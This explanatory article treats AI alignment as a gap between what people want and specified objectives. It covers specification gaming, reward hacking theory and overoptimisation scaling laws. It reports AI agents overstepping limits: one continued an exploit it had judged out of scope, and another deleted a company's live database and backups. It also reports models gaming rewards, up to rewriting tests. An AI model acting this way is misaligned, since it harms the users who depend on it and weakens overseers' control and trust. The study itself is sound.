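# Human desires and stated objectives: is AI alignment a problem of specifying what people want?

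## What is the gap between what people want and what a machine is told to do?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. A machine has no direct access to what people want, so it works from an objective, which can be a formula, a reward, an instruction or a written document that defines success. People write these objectives or train them into the machine, and usually capture only part of what they had in mind. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this gap is and whether closing it would be enough to make powerful machines safe.

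### Wiener's warning and King Midas

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the problem in roughly its modern form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He started from the checkers programs of the day, which could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He argued that a machine that learns can be both effective and dangerous, because its designers may not understand what it did until long afterward.

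If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In Wiener's military example, programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because enough real push-button wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well produce a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200.

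Wiener concluded that people had better make certain they have given the machine the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was writing about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can usefully step in once it has begun. That condition matters as much as the demand, because the harm requires both a wrong purpose and no chance to correct it. The bottle factory's program is bad, but a weekly stock report would have limited the owner's loss to a week's bottles. Engineers can therefore work on either problem.

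Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, makes the same point with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and drink then turned to gold too. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) describes the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, apply the comparison to a careless prompt typed into an advanced AI.

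The factory owner knows he wants to sell his bottles, but the program leaves that out. Midas, however, said what he thought he wanted and was mistaken about it, so a machine that read his mind at that moment would also have ruined him. In an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell said that a request should be treated as evidence of what someone wants, never as conclusive proof. A sensible robot would have asked Midas whether he also wanted his food, drink and relatives turned to gold.

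### From a want to an outcome

Several translations lie between what a person wants and what results. The person states the want, and an engineer turns the statement into a formal objective that a computer can calculate. Training turns the objective into a signal, the numbers that adjust the system as it learns. The system acquires some behaviour, which has a result in the world.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses a shorter scheme with three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). Its example is a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The designer might implement this as a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. Three levels are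 enough to describe a failure, but the longer chain helps to find where it arose, as a boat-racing game from 2016 shows.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that raise the reward more likely. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other players. This fairly describes what OpenAI wanted, which was to test how well learning systems race. But it leaves out much that human players assume without being told, such as going round the course in the right direction and not setting the boat on fire.

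The failure occurred when the stated goal was translated into a formal objective. A learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, while human preferences are vague and depend on context. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this mismatch as still unsolved. OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they cared about. They had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the course, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round it.

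The points also served as the training signal, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, offer a second diagnosis of the failure at that stage. They treat the targets as badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal so that it learns faster. Shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged if it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), and an agent that moves from *s* to *s′* receives the difference, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). A boat that circles back to its starting point then gets no net reward from the trip, because the gains and losses cancel. Targets that reappear after each hit lack this property, so a boat can collect them for ever.

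The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. It is commonly called reward hacking when the exploited objective is a reward. It is also an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once something optimises it hard.

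The step from signal to behaviour can fail too, even when the objective is sound. DeepMind (2022) describes systems that competently pursue a wrong goal after training on a correct specification. In a video game, the damage is limited to a misleading score. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have ranked a boat that never finishes the race above human racers. Outside games, the result depends on facts that both the designer and the machine may lack. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work seems harmless given what is known, but then a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction.

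In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the alignment problem as a gap between what people want and the proxy that a system learns from. In one of their examples, a model optimises a piece of code. The new code runs fast and passes every test supplied, but it has a subtle bug on an input that nobody tested. This can happen without deception if the criterion is incomplete and the optimiser is capable. They also say the gap can close when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides whether the proof is valid, because a high score then means the machine has done what people want. Few tasks have such a checker, and "Drive safely and comfortably", another of their examples, does not.

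### Reward models and human feedback

Language models add more steps to the chain. They first learn to predict the next word in text from the internet. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this differs from the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Nobody knows how to write that second objective as a formula, but people can often recognise a good answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability.

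*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people compare two answers to the same query and choose the better one, and engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The wider the gap between two scores, the more confidently the reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. In an early experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these judgements, the robot could do a backflip without anyone having to define one.

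The formal objective is now a reward model trained to predict people's choices, and it has its own errors. Raters may misjudge an answer, or the model may mispredict which answer they would choose. Krakovna and colleagues note that a system can game a learned reward much as the boat gamed its targets.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced two further terms that divide the chain, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what people want. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. The CoastRunners agent failed on outer alignment alone, since it pursued the points that OpenAI trained it to get. Hubinger and colleagues used inner alignment more narrowly, for trained systems that themselves search for plans that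 score well on some internal objective. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also gives the looser sense, whether a system in operation keeps to its training objective.

### Three readings of "want"

So far we have assumed that the person has a want at the start of the chain and knows what it is. Suppose someone says they want to be asleep by eleven, but most nights they scroll on their phone until one. Given time to think about it, they would instead say that they want to be rested for work, that they would happily give up the hour of videos but not the messages from a sister abroad, and that they quite like one late night a week.

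The scrolling shows a revealed preference, what a person's choices suggest they want. The eleven o'clock limit is a stated preference. The Sunday answer comes closest to reflective values, what a person would endorse after informed and careful thought. A machine that followed the revealed preference would keep showing videos. For example, Quanta Magazine reported in 2020 that YouTube's recommendation algorithms aimed to maximise viewing time. A machine that followed the stated preference would lock the phone at eleven without making an exception for the sister. It is harder to design a machine to follow the reflective answer, because until Sunday the person had neither said it nor acted on it.

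The philosopher Gabriel (2020) draws finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, where he lists six things a machine could align with and finds problems with each. The third column of the table below applies them to the bedtime case.

| Target | The machine does what... | At eleven at night | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Locks the phone in the middle of the sister's message | Literal obedience, as with Midas |
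| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | Stops the videos and lets the message through | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour shows I prefer | Plays the next video | People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | I would want if rational and informed | Winds the evening down, except on the weekly late night | A well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
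| Interests | is best for me, objectively | Enforces a healthy night's sleep | My interests do not settle what I may do to other people |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Depends on the weight that the values give to health and to being left alone | Someone must decide which values, and whose |

Stated preferences correspond to instructions and expressed intentions, and reflective values come nearest to informed preferences. Interests and values are different kinds of target, because neither has to be something the person wants. A machine designed to serve someone's interests could send them to bed against their habits, their words and their considered judgement. Gabriel prefers principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on what the machine may do, and that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Anyone who complains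 that a machine "did not do what we wanted" therefore needs to say which of these targets it missed.

### The core of the problem, or one part of it?

Russell (2022) makes the strongest claim for the importance of the gap in *If We Succeed*. Russell argues that a highly competent machine, combined with people's inability to specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough to cause catastrophe, even if the machine develops no purposes of its own. Russell concludes that the ordinary way of building AI, in which people set a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, is itself a mistake.

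*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* counts specification as one of two problems. The other is that a system may learn and pursue something different even when the specification is correct. A 2026 incident that Großmann cites seems to illustrate this second problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents had taken part in the attack. One agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and continued. A clearer account of what people intended would hardly have helped, because the agent had already recognised that the exploit was outside the intended scope. A defender of Russell's view could reply that training may have rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than it penalised exceeding limits,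 in which case the fault would lie in the objective. We can't tell from the agent's words alone which explanation is correct.

Großmann doubts that human values can supply a single target, because they are too varied and changeable. Some dangers would also remain even if the objective perfectly matched what people want. Rudner and Toner mention designers with malicious intentions. Russell worries about people who deploy unsafe systems on purpose, and about a civilisation that grows feeble as machines take over its management. Whether the gap is the core of the control problem or only one part of it depends on how much of the danger would remain with a complete and correct objective, and on whether anyone could write one.

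## Why can people not write down everything they want?

### The Outcome Pump

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that wishes take more words to state fully than they seem to, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The essay describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind that uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The user gets that outcome, however it happens to come about.

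In the story, someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside. The pump does not understand English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets the specification because it moves her far from the centre.

The user could add that she must be alive, but the pump could then deliver her in a coma. If the user adds that she must be unhurt, a firefighter may die bringing her out. If the user rules out any deaths, the fire may spread to the house next door. People's wants also conflict. Most people would accept a broken wrist to get their mother out. They would also accept a small risk to a firefighter, but not the firefighter's near-certain death. A list of conditions doesn't specify how much of one want to give up for another, so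 the user would have to supply that too.

People seldom notice the missing conditions because they don't consider plans they would find appalling. A neighbour who hears "get my mother out" does not think of blowing up the building, so nobody thinks to forbid it, but the pump does not rule out such plans. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The complexity-of-value thesis holds that no short formula, such as "maximise happiness", reproduces the judgements that people make about outcomes. A full description would be long but still finite, since a finite brain makes the judgements. Its length can be measured in bits, each of which answers one yes-or-no question. In a comment, Yudkowsky guessed at a few tens of thousands of bits, used 13,333 as a sample figure, and added that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose roughly the same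 problem. At eight bits a character, 13,333 bits would fit on one typed page, and a billion would fill about 75,000 pages.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct a common misreading. The essay is about how much information has to enter a machine's preferences, and Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want. That is why the story uses a mindless pump, which has no beliefs about people that could be mistaken. Critics replied that language models already carry out requests as people mean them, and do not merely understand them. Yudkowsky also wrote in the note that the essay takes no position on how hard it would be to supply the information, which people could perhaps do by simply typing in 13,333 answers.

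So the essay shows that a short wish is not enough for a very powerful machine, but it doesn't show that people can't write a long one. If a page of text might be enough, we need another reason why nobody has written it.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem between people for decades. A principal hires an agent and writes a contract so that the agent's interests match the principal's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective to such a contract. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A reward function has the same form, because it assigns a number to each combination of state and action. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM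 Alignment*, extend the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

Real contracts are far from complete. A farmer may promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 without listing any exceptions, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

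Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons economists and lawyers give for gaps in contracts. The parties may fail to foresee an event. They may foresee it but decide that a clause would cost more than it is worth. For example, few people would pay a lawyer to draft a hurricane clause for a $200 sale of peas. They may leave out a term because no court could verify whether the parties had kept it. They may leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more.

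People who design rewards face close versions of all these obstacles. They fail to imagine side effects, they have limited engineering time, and no known training method can turn some of their goals into a signal. They also plan to revise the reward after seeing how the system behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The comparison supports "predictable" better than "unavoidable", because some of these obstacles are only limits on time or money, and easier drafting or testing would close some of the gaps.

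### What fills the gaps?

People willingly trade on incomplete contracts because other things, including the law, supply the missing terms. The New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, a section of the state's commercial code, lets two parties conclude a sale without mentioning a price. The price is then a reasonable one at the time of delivery.

Custom supplies many more unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. The robot learned the job in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. It knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human mover on the same terms would walk round the vase. The mover's contract has an implied term against breaking things, and the mover might have to pay for the vase, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

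Shared norms can also narrow disagreements about events that nobody foresaw. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, model a buyer and a seller who face an unexpected hardship, in which the buyer can make a full concession, a partial one or none. If both care only about themselves, the buyer offers nothing and the seller feels entitled to a full concession. The aggrieved seller then cuts corners. As each side puts more weight on the other's welfare, their ideas of a reasonable concession move closer together, and at equal weights they coincide. Frydlinger and Hart argue that writing principles such as loyalty and equity into the contract increases this weight. These principles help the parties settle unforeseen events as they arise, even though they do not prescribe a response to any particular one.

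When neither law nor custom settles a question, somebody still has to decide it. The economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize for work on who that should be. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), he calls this authority the residual control right. In his theory, owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about its use. A person who supervises a machine and can stop it in time keeps this right. If the machine acts unsupervised, what it does will depend on whatever habits its training produced.

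None of these supports automatically applies to a machine. Courts act after the event, so they are little help with the fast, irrevocable actions that worried Wiener. A robot has no wages to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feels no shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that, in place of the mover's common sense, a machine will need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that predicted condemnation as a loss.

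They advise against writing the norms themselves into the machine, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even "don't break the vase" has exceptions. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Stanczak and colleagues give the more everyday example of a chatbot that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. They propose drawing on social norms, welfare economics and written principles, but deliberately don't say how to implement this. Both papers set out research programmes, and neither demonstrates a machine that reliably fills the gaps in its instructions.

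### Three causes of incompleteness

Objectives come out incomplete for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

People leave out some wants because they don't think to mention them. The vase is one example, and even a very small request can leave out several. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Stereo sound sends a different channel to each ear, so the assistant has to switch to mono. It also has to correct a lopsided balance setting and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound settings change. The user would readily agree to these steps but didn't ask for any of them.

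The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of 205 such scenarios. This result doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and did not let the assistants ask questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. More thought and testing do help with wants of this kind, but nobody can tell from a list how much it still leaves out.

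Hart's example of a power plant beside a coal mine shows that people can name what they want without being able to specify it. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. A clause limiting ash would now be easy to write, but without one in the contract, the mine may be within its rights to supply coal that is full of it.

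Other wants are hard to put into words even in hindsight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that engineers can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but that it is much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Most drivers recognise courtesy when they see it but could not define it. Spending longer on the specification helps little with wants like these, so engineers use human judgements instead, as with the simulated backflip.

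Finally, people cannot write down wants they have not formed yet. In the case behind Frydlinger and Hart's model, a health authority agrees a budget with a group of hospital doctors. Then fewer family doctors look after their own patients in hospital, and the group's workload grows. The two sides may never have had a view about the right budget for that situation. If so, even perfect questioning at the start would not have revealed one. They would have to form a view once the workload grew, and an objective that set the budget beforehand would set it arbitrarily.

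One way around all three is to write down a procedure instead of a description. Hart recounts a proposal by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in which the contract contains a game for the parties to play later. The mine's manager announces what the coal costs to produce, the power plant may challenge the figure, and large fines make honesty the best strategy for both. In theory, this lets rational parties manage without much of the missing detail. But Hart knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism, and concluded that people are not fully rational.

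### Do narrow tasks escape the problem?

Engineers can object that a limited objective should be enough for a limited task, and that they specify such objectives successfully every day. A program that plays chess or sorts a list of names does not need a theory of human flourishing.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns a machine with "unlimited or rather extremely large amounts of power". How much of human value an objective must contain depends on what the machine can do. A chess program can only output moves, so nobody needs to forbid it from threatening its opponent. The Outcome Pump also had a narrow task, to move one person out of one building, but nothing limited how it could do so.

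A contract's length matters less than how much harm its gaps allow. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked which public services a government can safely hand to a private contractor. They concluded that outsourcing makes sense for garbage collection but that the case for it is weak for maximum-security prisons. Prison contracts are quite elaborate, with terms on food, hygiene, health care and education. But they leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards.

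Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *AM-Bench* on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and gave agents either full instructions or versions with something vague or missing. They scored every version of a task against the same goal and constraints. They ran five models, each in four software frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives results for the full instructions and for the versions with a part missing.

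| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The top row supports the engineers, since agents almost always keep the constraints of a bounded task when someone lists them. The bottom row shows where the objection fails. An agent that isn't given a goal usually fails to finish, which the user will notice. But leaving out the constraints doesn't change how often the agent finishes, so a user who counts finished tasks gets no warning.

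The agents also rarely asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance in the bottom row only to 9.4 per cent. The result is partly due to the test's design, since it withholds rules and then scores agents on them, and a human contractor might have opened the same forbidden file. But users also often leave out rules they care about. Huang and colleagues could list every constraint because they had written the tests, and someone with a new task has no such list.

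Some narrow tasks also carry a risk of serious damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied routine software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. For each of 69 kinds of task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, the object and how far the effects of a mistake would spread. When agents acted, they touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the system. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. But the agents were barely more reluctant to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to shared systems.

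Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Nothing in its instructions kept it there, and it deleted the company's live database and its backups. Asking a person to approve each action could catch such errors, but only if the person reads the requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see.

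## How much harm does an incomplete objective do?

Leaving something out of an objective does no harm if pursuing the objective doesn't affect it. Russell argued in 2014 that a capable machine often will affect it. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. For example, a self-driving car rewarded only for arriving early will sacrifice its passengers' comfort by braking hard, because gentle braking takes longer.

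### How AI researchers rate the argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about this argument. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's essay, then said whether it described an important problem, how valuable it was to work on the problem now, and how hard the problem was compared with others in AI.

In the first wave, in 2016, two thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. But according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 63 per cent thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems, although 75 per cent thought it at least as hard. The October 2023 wave, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents and almost identical questions. Just over half of those who saw the argument called the problem very important or among the most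 important in the field. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 15 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, and that the invitation did not mention risk. A bigger problem is that the excerpt also contained Russell's claim that capable systems will protect their own existence and gather resources. The ratings therefore don't isolate the point about omitted variables, which mathematics can test more directly.

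### When does a partial objective make things worse?

Suppose a town divides a budget of 12 units between roads, schools and drains. Each contributes the square root of what the town spends on it, so the first unit does more good than the tenth. True value is the sum of the three contributions. A machine sets the budget using a proxy that counts only roads and schools.

| Roads, schools, drains | Proxy | True value |
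|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The town starts out overspending on drains, so raising the incomplete proxy at first raises true value too. True value peaks at a split of 4, 4, 4. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. Most of the loss comes from taking the last unit from the drains, which adds 0.21 to the proxy but removes 0.79 from true value. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement and no sign that true value had started to fall.

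In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a decline like this must happen. In their model, the world has a number of attributes, and people want more of each, but the attributes compete, like items in a budget. The proxy includes only some of them, and a robot keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy any further. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the proxy by trading some of an omitted attribute for more of an included one.

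A minimum need not be disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns or rising costs can ensure. (Formally, the feasible states above any given utility must form a compact set.) Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result holds for any starting point, optimisation method and choice of attributes to leave out. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the proxy includes, utility eventually drops below where it started.

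The harm depends on how bad things get when the omitted good runs out. The town has diminishing returns, but its losses are limited because the value its drains contribute cannot fall below zero. It ends only 0.26 worse off than it began. If it had started by spending all 12 on drains, it would have gained, from 3.46 to 4.90. If the third item were drinking water, and its contribution were the logarithm of the spending instead of the square root, true value would fall without limit as spending on water approached zero.

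In NeurIPS's reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer summarised the theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. That fairly describes what the theorem assumes, but the theorem also shows that a robot will end up in the bad region even if it isn't aiming for it. The reviewers also questioned how well the model applies to real systems, and it does leave out much that restrains them, such as a person who notices the drains and switches the robot off.

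### Which proxies can never mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however a machine optimises it. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) but *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′).

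Moving from policy π to policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. In this house, a designer can safely leave out rooms as long as together they matter no more than any single room included.

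That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns nothing on the proxy but a full point of true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If a machine can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is useless because it rates all policies the same. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so one can picture policies as points on a map, with the proxy and the true reward as two tilted planes above it. If the planes slope in different directions, some step on the map raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering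 only policies that score nearly as high as possible doesn't help, since small steps of this kind are still available among them.

If the machine can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist as long as the policies do not all lie on one line in the map. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original result. Two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank them correctly, wrongly or equally, so no proxy can be imperfect but still useful.

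The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a proxy counts as hackable if a misleading step exists, even if a machine never takes it. The definition also covers harmless disagreements, in which a policy does a lot of good that the proxy ignores. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They also cite earlier experiments in which researchers hand-built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

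*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". It proposes starting from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. This is closer to how people ordinarily use the term, but it means safety has to be measured case by case.

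### Measuring the turn

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It covers several mechanisms that do different amounts of harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a list of four in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The mildest way a proxy can fail is through noise. If a proxy equals the true reward plus random error, the highest scores are partly luck. When truth and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so true reward still rises with the proxy. True reward can fall when optimisation goes beyond the cases in which the proxy worked. For example, longer answers may be better in a reward model's training data, so the model favours length even where extra length no longer helps. Optimisation can also raise a feature that accompanies quality without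 causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Finally, a system may deliberately manipulate the measure.

Gao and colleagues wanted to see where true reward starts to fall. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the people. They called its scores the gold reward and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its choices. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far either method had moved the model from its starting behaviour by a distance *d*, the square root of a statistical quantity called the KL divergence. The change in gold reward, *R*, followed two curves:

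- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α represents the early benefit of optimising, and β represents how quickly the proxy breaks down. Under best-of-*n*, gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

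Larger reward models broke down more slowly, and more training data helped. A language model with five times as many parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as the smaller one and exploited the proxy no more than it did. That was reassuring, but the experiment compared only two sizes of model, both from the GPT-3 family and too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. The researchers warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could. The experiment also treated the gold model as infallible, so it did not account for errors in human ratings.

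*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the research since then and conclude that exploitation grows more serious as models become more capable, progressing from padding answers to rewriting tests. If so, the earlier reassuring result about model size no longer holds.

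*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from this research that developers need to set a limit on optimisation before they know where the danger begins. It argues that designers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that the loss of control may be irreversible by the time a powerful general-purpose system passes it. Gao and colleagues did predict part of the curve in advance, but only because they had a gold reward to measure. The town's machine has no such measure, and neither does a developer whose only evidence is the proxy. The argument is weakest where it moves from "we don't know where it breaks" to "it probably breaks badly". The town's proxy also breaks, but the loss is 18 per cent of the best possible value.

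### Is every error fatal?

Yudkowsky has defended the much stronger claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future which doesn't inherit human values in reliable detail will contain almost nothing of worth. If an otherwise perfect description of what people value left out boredom, the future might consist of one ideal experience replayed forever. He has also suggested that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, small random changes to it would quickly destroy the value of what a machine built from it.

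The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind this in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". The closest he found is a version of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values that agree across ordinary options may not agree at all across the far larger space that extreme optimisation searches. If they don't, the best option by the slightly wrong values is no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

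Carlsmith says that this argument is far from conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites an observation by Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, that Yudkowsky's examples are errors of a rather specific kind. Each removes a whole dimension of value, such as boredom or consciousness.

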